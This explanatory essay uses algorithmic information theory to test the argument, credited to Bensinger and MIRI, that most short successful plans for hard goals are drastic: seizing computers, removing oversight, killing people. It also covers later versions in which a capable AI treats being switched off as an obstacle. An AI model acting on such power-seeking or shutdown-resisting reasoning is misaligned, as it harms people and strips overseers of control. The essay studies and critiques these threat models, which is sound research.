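# Do power-seeking plans have shorter descriptions than benign ones?

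## How the length of a plan is measured

Research on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) often asks how a very capable system would reach a goal that people find hard, such as a major scientific invention. Some writers expect that most ways of reaching such a goal are *drastic*, meaning that they involve large, hard-to-reverse gains in control, such as seizing resources, copying the system onto other machines or removing human oversight. Others think that *benign* plans, which reach a similar result without such gains or serious harm, are about as easy to find. A plan is a sequence of actions, or a program that outputs one, meant to bring about a stated result. There are infinitely many plans, so a claim about "most" of them needs a rule for how much each one counts. The usual rule gives shorter plans more weight. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, a 2023 essay by Rob Bensinger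 of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a random draw from all writable plans, "weighted by length, in any extant formal language", and concludes that a plan which achieved a superhuman technological goal would very probably kill everyone.

The essay's example of such a goal is fast whole-brain emulation, a computer simulation of a human brain that runs faster than the original. Suppose the research needs enormous computing power. One plan is to break into computers around the world and run the research on them. Another is to pay for the computers. Which plan takes more bits to write down?

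Counting the characters in a plan's English description is a quick but poor way to measure its length. "Use every computer you can reach" has 32 characters. The law-abiding version, "use every computer you can reach whose owner agrees", has 51, so respect for owners seems to add 19. But "rent a data centre", which is also law-abiding, has only 18. All three phrases leave out nearly everything: how to break into a machine, how to pay for one, and how to build an emulation once the machines are running. A useful measure of length has to count these missing details.

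The suspicion that the drastic plan is the typical one comes from *instrumental convergence*, the thesis that the same intermediate steps, such as gaining resources, serve many different final goals. An agent that wants to cure a disease and an agent that wants to prove theorems would both do better with more computers, more money and nobody able to switch them off. MIRI applies the thesis to the plans themselves, regardless of which kind of agent carries them out. But the thesis is about how useful these steps are, not how short their descriptions are. A fusion reactor, for example, would help with many projects, but its blueprints would be long.

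### Bits, programs and weights

The *description length* of something is the number of bits it takes to write it down in a given language. If a robot has four possible moves, each move takes two bits to write down, so a list of 1,000 moves takes 2,000 bits. If the robot always goes forward, the same list can be written as "repeat forward 1000 times", which is 25 characters, or 200 bits at eight bits a character.

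*Kolmogorov complexity*, K(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x on a fixed universal computer, one that can imitate any other computer given the right instructions. In symbols, K(x) = min{|p| : U(p) = x}, where |p| is the length of program p in bits and U is the computer. The always-forward robot has a K of at most a couple of hundred bits. A robot that picks its 1,000 moves by tossing coins almost certainly has a K close to 2,000 bits. There are 2²⁰⁰⁰ possible lists of moves but fewer than 2¹⁹⁹⁰ programs shorter than 1,990 bits, so fewer than one list in a thousand can be compressed by more than ten bits.

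Patterns that shorten a description can be hard to see. Stefansson and Johansson (2021), in *Computing Complexity-aware Plans Using Kolmogorov Complexity*, give the example of the digits 1234567891011…, which have no apparent statistical regularity although a very small counting program prints them. This is also why nobody can compute K in general. Any program that outputs x gives an upper bound on K(x), but any sound system of axioms has a threshold above which it cannot prove a lower bound on K for a particular string. Writing down a short drastic plan therefore shows that drastic plans can be short, but there is no comparable way to show that every benign alternative is longer, at least for plans of substantial size.

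Turning lengths into probabilities requires one more condition. If each of the 2ⁿ strings of n bits had a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, the weights at each length would add up to 1, and the total over all lengths would be infinite. The programs must therefore be *prefix-free*, which means that no valid program is the beginning of another. The weights of prefix-free programs never add up to more than 1. For example, the programs 0, 10, 110 and 111 are prefix-free, and their weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 add up to 1. Adding 01 would break the rule, because a computer that had read the 0 could not tell whether to stop. From here on, K means the prefix-free version.

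A *simplicity-weighted prior* is a probability distribution that gives a program of n bits a weight proportional to 2⁻ⁿ, the probability that n fair coin tosses spell out the program. A 10-bit program gets 1/1,024 and a 20-bit program about one millionth. If several programs output the same plan, their weights add. One program of 10 bits and four of 12 bits give the plan 1/1,024 + 4/4,096, twice the weight it gets from the shortest program alone. *Very simple Chaitin machines for concrete AIT* notes that the shortest program generally dominates such sums. Up to a constant factor, a plan's total weight equals 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length of its shortest program. This does not extend to a whole class of plans, where many longer plans can together outweigh the shortest one.

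The preference for short programs is only partly arbitrary. At most 1,000 programs can each have a probability of 0.001 or more, and a similar limit holds for any other threshold, so in any distribution over infinitely many programs, probabilities must approach zero as the programs get longer. But halving the weight with each additional bit is a choice, and a distribution could rank any two particular plans in either order.

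*Conditional complexity*, K(x|y), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x on a computer given y as input. Let y be a password of 1,000 random bits and let x be the action of typing it in. K(x) is then about 1,000 bits, because the program has to contain the password. K(x|y) might be 20 bits, enough for an instruction to copy the input. Since a plan's length depends on what the computer is given, two plans have to be compared using the same y. In *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?*, Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen (2025) suggest that a large language model could provide a rough measure of this kind, since it assigns probabilities to texts and has much of human experience as its y. A plan with probability 1/1,024 under the model would count as ten bits long. They treat the idea as science fiction, and people would still have to agree on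 which model to use.

Conditional complexity makes the brain-emulation case more manageable. Suppose that the two plans share the same research instructions, r, and differ only in how they obtain computers: one adds instructions s for seizing them and the other adds instructions b for buying time on them. The complexity of a pair is the complexity of one part plus that of the other part given the first, up to a constant. So the gap between the plans is

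K(s|r*) − K(b|r*), up to a constant,

where r* is the shortest program for r. Millions of bits of neuroscience drop out. What remains is whether break-ins or purchases take longer to specify for a reader who already knows how to emulate a brain. A break-in needs particular software flaws or a routine that looks for them. A purchase needs accounts and contracts, or a routine that negotiates them. It is not obvious which is longer, and the constant could swamp the difference. For the small language that the computer scientist John Tromp designed, Bauwens and colleagues report a proved bound on the complexity of a pair with a constant of 1,876 bits.

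### Changing the language

K depends on the choice of computer, or equivalently of programming language. The *invariance theorem* limits the damage. If U is a universal language of the kind that defines K, and V is any other language, there is a constant c such that

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c for every x.

The inequality holds because an interpreter for V, written in U, can be put in front of any V program to make a U program with the same output. The constant c is the length of the interpreter. *From Philosophy to Program Size*, by Gregory Chaitin, one of the founders of the field, gives the same inequality with the interpreter's length as the constant. If both languages are universal, the same argument works in both directions, so switching between them changes the length of any plan by at most a fixed amount, however long the plan is.

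Andrey Kolmogorov expected the fixed amount to be hundreds of bits for reasonable languages, and thought this harmless for an object like the text of *War and Peace*. Tromp compressed a universal program for his language to 425 bits. Some constants within a single language are smaller. In the version of LISP that Chaitin uses in *The Limits of Mathematics*, a program for a pair of strings needs at most 56 bits more than the programs for the two strings combined. For languages that programmers actually use, Bauwens and colleagues put the constants much higher, between 10,000 and 100,000 bits, judging by the size of old interpreters.

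A few hundred bits, though negligible in a novel, matter a great deal in a simplicity-weighted prior because description length is in the exponent. A difference of 300 bits changes the prior probability by a factor of about 10⁹⁰. The mathematician Leonid Levin observed in the 1970s that when complexity appears in an exponent, a constant can be only tens of bits to be acceptable in practice.

Changing the description language can reverse which plan is shorter, as an invented example shows. In one language, the drastic plan takes 1,000 bits and the benign plan takes 1,100, including 300 to specify what belongs to other people so that the plan can leave it alone. The prior therefore makes the drastic plan 2¹⁰⁰ times as probable as the benign one. A second language has a built-in instruction for ownership that takes 10 bits, and it adds one bit to every program to make room for that instruction.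 The drastic plan now takes 1,001 bits and the benign plan 811, so the prior makes the benign plan 2¹⁹⁰ times as probable, although the actions in both plans are the same as before. This is consistent with the invariance theorem, because an interpreter for the second language would need only a little over 300 bits in the first.

A language can also be designed to favour a particular plan. Starting from any universal language, we can define a new one in which the program 0 outputs that plan, while 1 followed by an old program runs the old program. The new language is still universal, and the shortest description of every other plan is only one bit longer. But successful plans for a hard goal had a tiny total weight under the old language, so if the favoured plan succeeds, it now has nearly all the weight among successful plans. This works whether the favoured plan is drastic or benign, so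 no general theorem about simplicity priors can determine what fraction of successful plans is drastic without an extra assumption about the language.

MIRI assumes something of this kind when it writes "any extant formal language", which excludes languages rigged for the purpose. That restriction is sensible, but the invariance theorem does not show that existing languages agree, given how long their interpreters are. However, the constant is only an upper bound on how much a change of language can alter a plan's length. The lengths of two plans that draw on the same concepts will presumably rise or fall together when the language changes, so the difference between them may change much less than the worst case permits. A change of language can always reverse which plan is shorter, but how likely that is depends on the plans. Anyone who claims a gap of a hundred bits between them needs a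 reason to think that the language did not create it.

### Plan, goal, finder and outcome

Even in a fixed language, it is a mistake in arguments about plans to measure the description length of one thing and draw a conclusion about another. Four things in the brain-emulation case have a description length. The *goal* is a test that a computer could apply to a state of the world to check whether it contains a fast and faithful emulation. The *plan* is the sequence of actions. The *program that finds the plan* might be a search procedure or a trained neural network. The *outcome* is the state of the world afterwards, including the emulation and everything else that changed along the way.

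Stefansson and Johansson separate some of these in a simple setting. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation an agent may meet, and they measure it by the K of the action sequence it produces from a given starting point. A policy written as a table with a million arbitrary entries has a very long description. If the robot following it meets only situations where the entry is "forward", the action sequence still has a very short description.

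The length of the goal does put a ceiling on the length of one plan. Consider a program that runs through all action sequences in a fixed order, predicts the result of each with a model of the world, and stops at the first one that passes the test. If any sequence passes, this program outputs a successful plan, and so

K(plan) ≤ K(goal) + K(world model) + a constant,

where the constant covers the search routine. The search could take longer than the age of the universe, which makes no difference, because K ignores running time. The plan that comes out might consist of a billion ingenious steps and look hopelessly complicated to anyone who read it. Its description is short all the same if the test and the world model are.

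An older debate about human values involved the same distinctions. In *Complexity of value*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky describes the idea that an AI able to do the right thing without further human guidance would need preferences containing a large amount of data. This is a claim about the length of a goal, and *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome*, a post on the forum LessWrong, warns against applying it to the future that the goal would produce. The post gives the example of an alien who has all the values of a typical human but also wants, above everything else, to fill the universe with "orgasmium", matter arranged only for pleasure. His values are at least as complex as a typical human's, but if he passed them on to a superintelligent AI, the resulting universe would be rather simple. The post adds that simple values need not lead to simple outcomes either.

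Something can be intricate and hard to achieve yet have a short description. The Mandelbrot set, for example, is endlessly detailed but comes from a one-line formula. The same applies to the alien case, even though filling a universe with anything takes starships, fusion power and the defeat of rival civilisations, none of which sounds simple. A request for a civilisation that has conquered its galaxy is a few words long, and if a search through a model of the galaxy finds one, "the first one the search finds" specifies it completely.

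This reasoning covers only the solution that the search returns. The equation sin x = 0 is short and has infinitely many roots. The root x = 0 is short to write down, but a typical root far along the line is π times an enormous number with no pattern in its digits. Likewise, a short goal guarantees one fairly short plan, given a short model of the world, but any number of long plans can also achieve it. Whether the short plan is drastic depends on the world and the order of the search, and the inequality covers neither. A result about short goals also can't substitute for a result about short plans. This distinction matters because the formal theorems on power-seeking concern reward functions, which represent goals by assigning a number to each state of the world.

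### The share of drastic plans

With a language and a goal fixed, the claim that most plans are drastic becomes a fraction. Let S be the set of programs whose plans achieve the goal, and let D be the part of S whose plans are drastic. Then

drastic share = (sum of 2^(−|p|) over all p in D) ÷ (sum of 2^(−|p|) over all p in S).

Neither sum includes plans that fail. Suppose the drastic successes are one program of 10 bits and two of 12 bits, with a total weight of 1.5/1,024. Suppose the other successes are one program of 11 bits and eight of 14 bits, with a total weight of 1/1,024. The drastic share is then 1.5 ÷ 2.5, or 60 per cent. The remaining 40 per cent need not all be benign. A plan that poisons a river without gaining control of anything is neither drastic nor benign, and it counts only in the lower sum.

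Real plans don't always succeed, so each plan's weight should be multiplied by its probability of success. A drastic plan that is five bits longer than a benign one starts with 1/32 of the benign plan's weight. If the drastic plan works 64 per cent of the time and the benign plan works 2 per cent of the time, their final weights are equal. An argument that control over resources makes success more likely can therefore raise the drastic plans' share of the weight without showing that any of them is short.

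Asking whether drastic plans are "simple" can mean three things. The first is whether any drastic plans are short. The search argument suggests that some can be, since a test for gaining control is itself a goal, and the test and the world model limit how long the shortest passing plan can be. The second is whether drastic plans are shorter than benign plans that achieve as much. If the emulation needs a million data centres, it isn't fair to compare a plan that commandeers a million with a plan that rents one. The third is whether drastic plans hold most of the total weight.

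The answers can differ. If the shortest drastic plan and the shortest benign plan both take 100 bits, drastic plans are short but no shorter than benign ones. If instead the only successful plans are one drastic plan of 100 bits and 1,000 benign plans of 105 bits each, the drastic plan is the shortest, but each benign plan has 1/32 of its weight. Together the benign plans have about 31 times its weight, so the drastic share of the total is 3 per cent. Swapping the labels makes the drastic share 97 per cent, even though the shortest plan is then benign.

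The relevant measure depends on how a system chooses its plan. If it always outputs the shortest successful plan, only that plan matters. If it draws at random from the prior until a plan works, the probability of getting a drastic plan is the drastic plans' share of the total weight of successful plans. MIRI's thought experiment uses a random draw, so its claim concerns total weight.

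## The view that most short plans for hard goals are drastic

Rob Bensinger, who wrote MIRI's essay, uses the random draw to explain where the danger of advanced AI comes from. He thinks people wrongly trace it to self-awareness or to something murky about "agents". In his view it comes from any action sequence that pushes the world into a state that is hard enough to reach, whoever or whatever carries it out. Thoughts and written text count as actions here, so an AI that only gives advice can still produce a dangerous plan. His argument goes roughly like this:

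1. Draw a plan at random from all the plans that anyone could write down, with more weight on short ones.
2. Learn only that the plan would achieve a superhumanly ambitious technological goal, such as fast whole-brain emulation.
3. Reaching a goal that hard usually takes a great deal of new knowledge and technology, enough to do many other dangerous things.
4. A plan is more likely to reach the goal if it also gathers as many resources as possible and eliminates potential threats.
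5. Human bodies, and the food, water and air that keep them alive, are resources. People are also potential threats, because they could build a rival AI.
6. Carrying out the plan would therefore very probably kill everyone.

Bensinger allows for exceptions and makes the claim only for the vast majority of successful plans.

The step about knowledge and technology suggests only that a successful plan would make great harm possible, not that the plan would do any. A laboratory that learned to simulate brains might also learn how to make a new nerve poison but never make it. The step about human bodies matters only for arguing that a plan that seizes control would also kill people, and a plan can be drastic without killing anyone. The case that most successful plans are drastic therefore rests mainly on the claim that gathering resources and removing threats makes success more likely.

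One commenter on Bensinger's MIRI essay points out that people have carried out many plans and none has killed everyone. The builders of the first atomic bomb even checked beforehand that it would not ignite the atmosphere. Bensinger already addresses this objection in the essay. He thinks people's plans seem safe because they have been weak, or because they came from human brains, which share many values and habits of thought. That is reasonable, since a plan drawn at random from all writable plans would rarely be one a person would think of. But if history is a poor guide to randomly drawn plans, it can't support Bensinger's claim either, so the claim has to rest on reasoning about plans' lengths and chances of success.

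### What success is worth in bits

Learning that a plan p would succeed multiplies its weight by s, its chance of success, which has the same effect as making the plan longer:

2^(−|p|) × s = 2^(−(|p| + log₂(1/s))).

A plan that works one time in ten gets the same weight as a plan that always works but is about 3.3 (log₂ 10) bits longer.

If a drastic step, such as seizing computers that a benign plan would otherwise rent, adds *a* bits to the plan and raises its chance of success from *s* to *t*, the drastic version has more weight than the benign one only if *a* is less than log₂(*t*/*s*). Since *t* cannot exceed 1, *a* must always be less than log₂(1/*s*) for the drastic version to have more weight.

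| Chance that the benign plan succeeds | Most bits that certain success is worth |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 |
| 1 in 10 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
| 1 in a million | 20 |
| 2⁻⁵⁰, or about 1 in 10¹⁵ | 50 |

Even 50 bits is only about six characters of text at eight bits a character, or one short sentence at one bit a character, which is roughly what good compression achieves for English. Nobody could fit instructions for breaking into the world's computers and keeping their owners out into that space. But 50 bits may be plenty to name one more target for a very capable program that the plan already contains. Bensinger's argument therefore works only if benign plans almost never reach the goal, or if the drastic additions take very few bits.

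Whether benign plans almost never succeed depends partly on how the goal is worded. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that people will develop whole-brain emulation eventually, whatever the plan. If the goal has no deadline, the plan of doing nothing counts as having a one in ten chance of success, and hardly any plan is shorter. Even a drastic plan that was certain to succeed would have less weight if it were more than 3.3 bits longer. Bensinger can exclude this case by requiring the plan to cause the emulation, but "pay a university to work on it until it is done" would still qualify. A deadline would exclude more benign plans. In the discussion of Alex Turner's *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* (2026), one defender of the argument considers programs that lead to a mind-uploading device within a month. Ordinary research might well have less than a 2⁻⁵⁰ chance of producing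 one that quickly.

But a tight deadline also makes drastic plans less likely to succeed. Seizing the world's computers and then emulating a brain is harder within a month than within a century, and people would try to stop it, whereas they might help a project they had approved. If the benign plan succeeds with probability 2⁻⁵⁰ and the drastic one with probability 2⁻²⁰, the drastic step is worth 30 bits, rather than the 50 it would be worth if the drastic plan were certain to succeed. Resistance would matter much less to an AI far more capable than people, and Bensinger expects advanced AI to become that capable. But a randomly drawn plan can use such an AI only if one already exists or the plan builds one.

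Drastic steps also have to compete with harmless precautions, such as a second supplier, a spare laboratory or a routine for catching errors, which gain weight by the same rule because they too make success more likely. Suppose that adding 15 bits of precautions would raise the benign plan's chance of success from 2⁻⁵⁰ to 2⁻⁵. The plan would then have the same weight as one that always works and is 20 bits longer than the original. To outweigh it, a drastic step would have to add fewer than 20 bits, whereas without the precautions it could add almost 50.

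The arithmetic gives particularly little support to the idea that successful plans gather *as many resources as possible*. Once a plan has enough computers to succeed 99 per cent of the time, taking all the others might raise that to 99.9 per cent. That gain is equivalent to about a hundredth of a bit, so it would hardly affect which plans are drawn at random. If plans that take everything dominate the draw, it will be because taking everything is shorter to describe than taking enough.

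### Many versions of the same plan

Drastic plans might also be more likely to be drawn because more of them work. Another commenter on MIRI's essay guesses that this is the reasoning behind it. If control over resources makes success more certain, more of the minor variations on a lethal plan will succeed, which raises the chance of drawing one of them. The commenter doubts that this is enough. A plan that makes its result nearly inevitable has many successful variations, but its length can outweigh them, and a fully worked-out plan for taking over the world might easily be longer than a simple harmless one.

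An invented example shows what is at stake. A benign recipe for emulation takes 100 bits and leaves another 40 bits of detail open, such as the dates and the order of the experiments. There are 2⁴⁰ ways to fill in the details, and 2¹⁰ of them work. A drastic recipe takes 120 bits and leaves the same amount of detail open, but 2³⁸ of its versions work, because spare resources make up for most mistakes. The total weights are

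- benign: 2¹⁰ × 2⁻¹⁴⁰ = 2⁻¹³⁰
- drastic: 2³⁸ × 2⁻¹⁶⁰ = 2⁻¹²²

and the drastic recipe wins by a factor of 256. If the drastic recipe takes 140 bits instead, its total falls to 2⁻¹⁴² and the benign recipe wins by a factor of 4,096. The two are level when the drastic recipe is 28 bits longer.

This repeats the earlier arithmetic, using the share of versions that work instead of the chance that a single plan works. Either can support the view that most short plans for hard goals are drastic, but using both would count the same sturdiness twice.

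Learning that the plan would succeed already gives lethal plans a boost, so the commenter doesn't need to add the assumption that the draw takes account of each plan's chance of success. The commenter has a stronger case that simpler, non-lethal plans might still be more likely. Bensinger gives reasons to think that drastic steps raise the chance of success, but he does not estimate by how much, or how many bits the steps take. Without both numbers, "very high probability" is a guess about whether a real takeover plan would fall above or below the 28 bits.

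### Plans that hand the work to a program

Another commenter in the same discussion agrees that most of the drawn plans would be dangerous, but for a different reason. The commenter thinks a typical plan would be "run this sketchy python program on your cluster, then do what it says", where the program is an extremely capable AI that would take over the world, though it might not kill everyone. That makes the argument look circular. Bensinger set out to show that hard tasks are dangerous whatever agent takes them on, but these plans are dangerous because they create a dangerous agent.

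There is a good reason to expect plans of this kind. A plan that spelled out all the research needed for brain emulation might take millions of bits. A program that can learn might take far fewer, because it could learn neuroscience from the internet and from experiments once it is running. If the full instructions took 1,000,000 bits and the learning program 100,000, the prior would favour the program by a factor of 2⁹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, and no realistic difference in their chances of success could make up for that. Plans with everything written out would then have almost no weight, whether drastic or benign. A blind search through all action sequences would be shorter still, but it would never finish in time, so knowing that the plan succeeds rules it out. The commenter expects short successful programs to be dangerous even if they have to run on modern hardware, but doubts that this is much of a guide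 to how AI will develop in practice.

Bensinger replies that the objection adds a step to the explanation of how a random action sequence destroys the world, but does not make his argument circular. Even if the plan involves building a powerful AI, or an AI that builds another AI, he would still say the core problem is that most random short plans that succeed at hard enough tasks kill us. He also has a practical reason for talking about action sequences. Someone who thinks the danger is in a program may hope to contain it, like a lion in a cage, by giving it no means of acting. But if the danger is in the actions, it remains when people carry them out on an AI's advice.

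He is right about circularity, since "most successful plans are dangerous" can be true because most successful plans build dangerous AIs. He is also right about advice, since "do what it says" is an instruction to people. But the reply doesn't support the claim that the danger is in the task itself. If nearly all the weight belongs to plans that build an AI, the outcome depends on what that AI does next. An AI that chooses actions purely for their chance of success will seize resources, but one that asks permission before it uses a computer may produce the same emulation without seizing anything. Which kind is more likely to be drawn depends on how long the two programs are, including any bits needed to state what the AI must leave alone, and on how often each succeeds.

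A short plan can also delegate the work to people. "Pay the best neuroscientists until they succeed" is short in any language that has words for such things, because the neuroscientists already exist and the plan does not have to describe how they think. Even if they had only one chance in a million of meeting the deadline, that would reduce the plan's weight only as much as 20 extra bits of length would, and the code for a new superhuman AI would probably take many more bits than that. So for goals that people have a small but real chance of reaching, plans that delegate to people could outweigh plans that build an AI from scratch. If a capable enough AI already exists, "ask the AI" is shorter than either, and whether that plan is drastic depends on the AI.

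A more modest version of Bensinger's claim avoids some of these problems. In the dialogue *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a speaker called John says that the problem lies in the difficulty of the search, and that people mistakenly locate it in the AI that makes the decisions. The other speaker describes this as the difficulty of specifying a search for powerful plans that don't kill everyone. This version needs only that drastic plans are fairly common and that nobody can reliably screen them out, not that most successful plans are drastic.

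### Later versions of the argument

Bensinger restated his case the following month, after the philosopher David Chalmers asked for an explicit argument with premises and a conclusion. In *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* (AGI is artificial general intelligence), he repeats that instrumental convergence holds for the action sequences themselves, but his premises are now about systems with goals. He argues that, by default, AI systems able to do advanced science will steer the world towards particular outcomes. For most outcomes that do not specifically involve human welfare, it would help to kill all humans if there were a reliable way to do so that took few resources. This condition concerns the resources needed to carry out the plan, however long its description. He says he discusses goals more in this version mainly because Chalmers's audience differs from his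 own.

The emphasis on goals continues in MIRI's *The Problem* (2025), which Bensinger mostly wrote and which Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares reviewed. It starts from the claim that an AI needs skill at getting round obstacles and a disposition to keep going if it is to finish a long task in an unpredictable world. The chess program Stockfish, for example, constantly changes its tactics but always plays to win. For a much more capable AI with the same persistence, a person who might interfere is an obstacle, and so is being switched off. The word "most" now applies to goals, in the claim that most of the goals such an AI could have would be very bad for people. *“Intelligent” (Usually) Implies “Incorrigible”*, part of the online material for Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, comes closer to the original argument. They argue that solving real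 problems means finding strategies the programmers did not foresee and going round obstacles instead of giving up, but their reasoning does not involve the length of those strategies.

This change affects how much a longer description counts against a plan. A system that maximises its chance of success would take every computer on Earth to get from 99 to 99.9 per cent, however many bits the extra steps took to describe. In a random draw, the same gain would make up for only about a hundredth of a bit of extra description. The commenter who raised the point about variations suspected that Bensinger had been assuming a maximiser all along, and the later versions of the argument fit that reading better than a random draw. But those versions rest on premises that also need defending. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that none of the leading defences of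 instrumental convergence establishes it in a form strong enough to show that AI systems would disempower humanity.

Turner objects that any such random draw already assumes something about how an AI chooses its plans. The defender of the draw who set the one-month deadline answers with an analogy. If two equal containers of gas are connected by an open sliding door, you will fail to close the door with more than 55 per cent of the gas particles on one side, because very few arrangements of the particles are like that. This is a good first explanation, even though a device that tracked the particles and worked the door fast enough could succeed. In the same way, "most programs that lead to mind uploading kill humanity" might be a good first explanation of why a particular AI would do so. The defender doesn't claim to know whether the two cases are alike.

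In a gas of a million particles, each equally likely to be on either side, the chance of finding more than 55 per cent on one side is below 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰, so only a very special door could produce that imbalance. Nobody has a comparable figure for programs that produce a brain emulation. Even a rough figure would require estimating how many bits it takes to describe steps such as gathering resources.

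## The view that steps useful for many goals are short to describe

Bensinger's argument needs an estimate of how many bits it takes to describe a step such as gathering resources, and nobody could get one by listing every purchase or break-in. A more general argument, which doesn't need such a list, is that a step that serves many goals must have a short description simply because it serves many goals. On this view, even the blueprints of a fusion reactor have a short description, though they fill many pages. A reader who knew physics and had unlimited time to search through designs could reproduce them from a one-line request for the best reactor.

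The argument builds on instrumental convergence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gave an early statement of that thesis, and Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* proposes a rough test for it. The test covers every program between 20 and 1,000 bits long that could serve as a workable measure of how good an outcome is, and treats each one as a goal. A class of strategies counts as convergent if it seems to contain the best findable strategy for at least 90 per cent of these goals. The test limits the length of the goals, but leaves open whether the steps that serve them are also short to describe.

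### A plan written as a search

The earlier search argument limited a plan's length by the lengths of the goal and the world model together. Suppose now that the search program can read a complete description of the environment, E, for free, and that it outputs the highest-scoring sequence of t actions (the first, if several tie) instead of the first one that passes a test. It then needs only t and the goal g, here a rule that scores outcomes, so

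K(best plan | E) ≤ K(g) + K(t) + a constant,

This is the *planner bound*. *Complexity distribution of agent policies* (Hernández-Orallo, 2013) proves a version in which the environment includes the rewards, so the bound given the environment is just K(t) plus a constant. Writing down t takes fewer than 30 bits for any plan of up to a million actions. So with a fixed deadline, the description of the best plan for a goal is at most a constant longer than the description of the goal.

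A thousand-move route through a large maze can look like a random list of turns, and writing out that list takes 2,000 bits at two bits a move. Someone who has the map can replace the list with "the shortest way out", because the turns can be worked out from the map.

The same reasoning could give a takeover plan a short description. Suppose the plan most likely to produce a brain emulation is to seize the world's computers. The plan might exploit thousands of software flaws, but the flaws are facts about E, so the program can find them instead of containing them. Given E, the plan's description is at most a constant longer than that of the test for a brain emulation.

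But this relies heavily on not counting the length of E. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) shows that, for an environment drawn at random with n states and m actions, the best deterministic policy contains n log m bits about that environment under any reward function that values some states more than others. With 1,000 states and four actions, that is 2,000 bits, as many as it would take to list an arbitrary action for each state. A simple goal therefore doesn't shorten the policy's description for a reader who doesn't know the environment. Without E, only the earlier, higher upper bound applies, and for the real world the length of E could be far greater than K(g).

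The planner bound also leaves out running time. Hernández-Orallo points out that it can fail for measures that count running time, such as Leonid Levin's, which adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program. Trying all 4¹⁰⁰⁰ sequences of 1,000 moves takes at least 2²⁰⁰⁰ steps, which adds at least 2,000 bits and cancels all that the search saved over writing out the list. A cleverer search would do better, but how much better depends on the problem. Hernández-Orallo gives the example of chess, where finding the win in the fewest moves is a hard computation even for someone who knows the rules and the opponent's replies.

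In a random draw, the bound applies in full only if a program can run for any length of time before it outputs a finished list of actions. If it has to meet a real-world deadline, the shortest program that works may be much longer.

Hernández-Orallo calls the result for policies "a very loose upper bound" and finds no lower bound. A complicated environment can have a trivial best plan, such as standing still. *Jelly Bean World* (2020), which describes a simulated world for testing agents that never stop learning, extends the argument to tasks without an end, but again gives only an upper bound. In the proof, the agent searches far enough ahead that looking further would not change the best action, so the best policy's description is at most a constant longer than the environment's.

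### From many goals to one short step

The planner bound uses one goal at a time, so it doesn't yet depend on convergence. Convergence becomes relevant with the *coding theorem*, the source of the earlier observation that the total weight of all programs for an output equals 2⁻ᴷ up to a constant factor. *A Geometric Coding Theorem* (2026) states the surprising part, which is that if many programs produce a string, a short program also produces it.

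A counting argument in an appendix to *The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025), a paper on control systems, shows why an output that many programs produce has a short description. Suppose at least 2ʳ programs of up to L bits produce the output. If L = 1,000 and r = 300, there are at most 2¹⁰⁰¹ programs of up to L bits, so at most 2⁷⁰¹ different outputs can have 2³⁰⁰ programs each. A computer can list those outputs by running all the programs side by side and counting how many produce each output. Any output on the list can then be described by its place there, which takes about 701 bits, plus about 30 bits to state the numbers 1,000 and 300 and a fixed number of bits for the instructions. The more programs an output has, the fewer outputs can have that many, so its place in the list can be stated in fewer bits.

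Now let the programs be goals. Give each goal g a weight of 2^(−|g|), and put the search program from the planner bound in front of it, with an instruction to output only the first step of the best plan. If the same step x is best for many goals, this produces many programs for x, and their total weight is at least a constant times W(x), the summed weight of those goals. By the coding theorem, which Ruffini also gives in a conditional form,

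K(x | E) ≤ log₂(1/W(x)) + a constant.

This *sharing bound* is derived from known results and is not a published theorem about goals and steps. It assumes a fixed number of actions and an environment that a computer can simulate, since otherwise the search might never return a step.

A similar bound holds for other computable weightings of goals. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) includes a proof that, for any computable distribution, the universal prior gives every output at least a constant times the probability that the distribution gives it. The constant depends on the length of the distribution's description, so a simple rule for weighting goals adds few bits to the bound. The choice of weighting still affects which steps count as widely shared. Arbital's test counts each goal once, whereas the simplicity weighting gives one 20-bit goal as much weight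 as 2⁹⁸⁰ goals of 1,000 bits.

The effect could in principle be large. The bound would be 0.15 bits plus the constant for a step that was best for 90 per cent of the goals in some simple distribution, and 900 bits plus the constant for a step that was best for only one of 2⁹⁰⁰ equally likely goals.

A small example shows the mechanism without the constant. A technician has eight equally likely tasks. Six begin with renting a server, one with ordering a chemical and one with phoning a colleague. In a code built for these eight tasks, a step that begins a fraction p of them ideally costs log₂(1/p) bits:

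| First step | Share of tasks | Ideal cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rent a server | 6 in 8 | 0.42 bits |
| Order a chemical | 1 in 8 | 3 bits |
| Phone a colleague | 1 in 8 | 3 bits |

No single message can be 0.42 bits long, but a code that packs many messages together can get arbitrarily close to that average. The server takes few bits to specify because so many tasks need it, and its price and technical details make no difference. However, changing the description language can shift lengths by hundreds of bits, far more than the gap of 2.58 bits, so the sharing bound is informative only when goals differ by factors much larger than six to one.

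### The subgoals that people choose

Psychologists have used the same effect to explain how people break up a task. In *Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy*, Solway, Diuk and colleagues (2014) simulated an agent that had to find its way through a set of connected rooms. The agent learned much faster with ready-made routines for reaching the doorways than when it chose every move separately, but routines for reaching certain corners made it learn more slowly than having no routines. They propose that the best set of subtasks minimises the number of bits needed to specify the solutions to a whole collection of tasks, when those solutions can reuse the subtasks. In the simulated rooms, the best set divides the map at the doorways.

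They also prove that the division with the shortest descriptions minimises the number of random tries, suitably averaged, that an agent needs to find the best solution to a task or subtask. This is closely related to drawing plans from a simplicity-weighted prior, because solutions that take fewer bits to describe come up more often in both cases.

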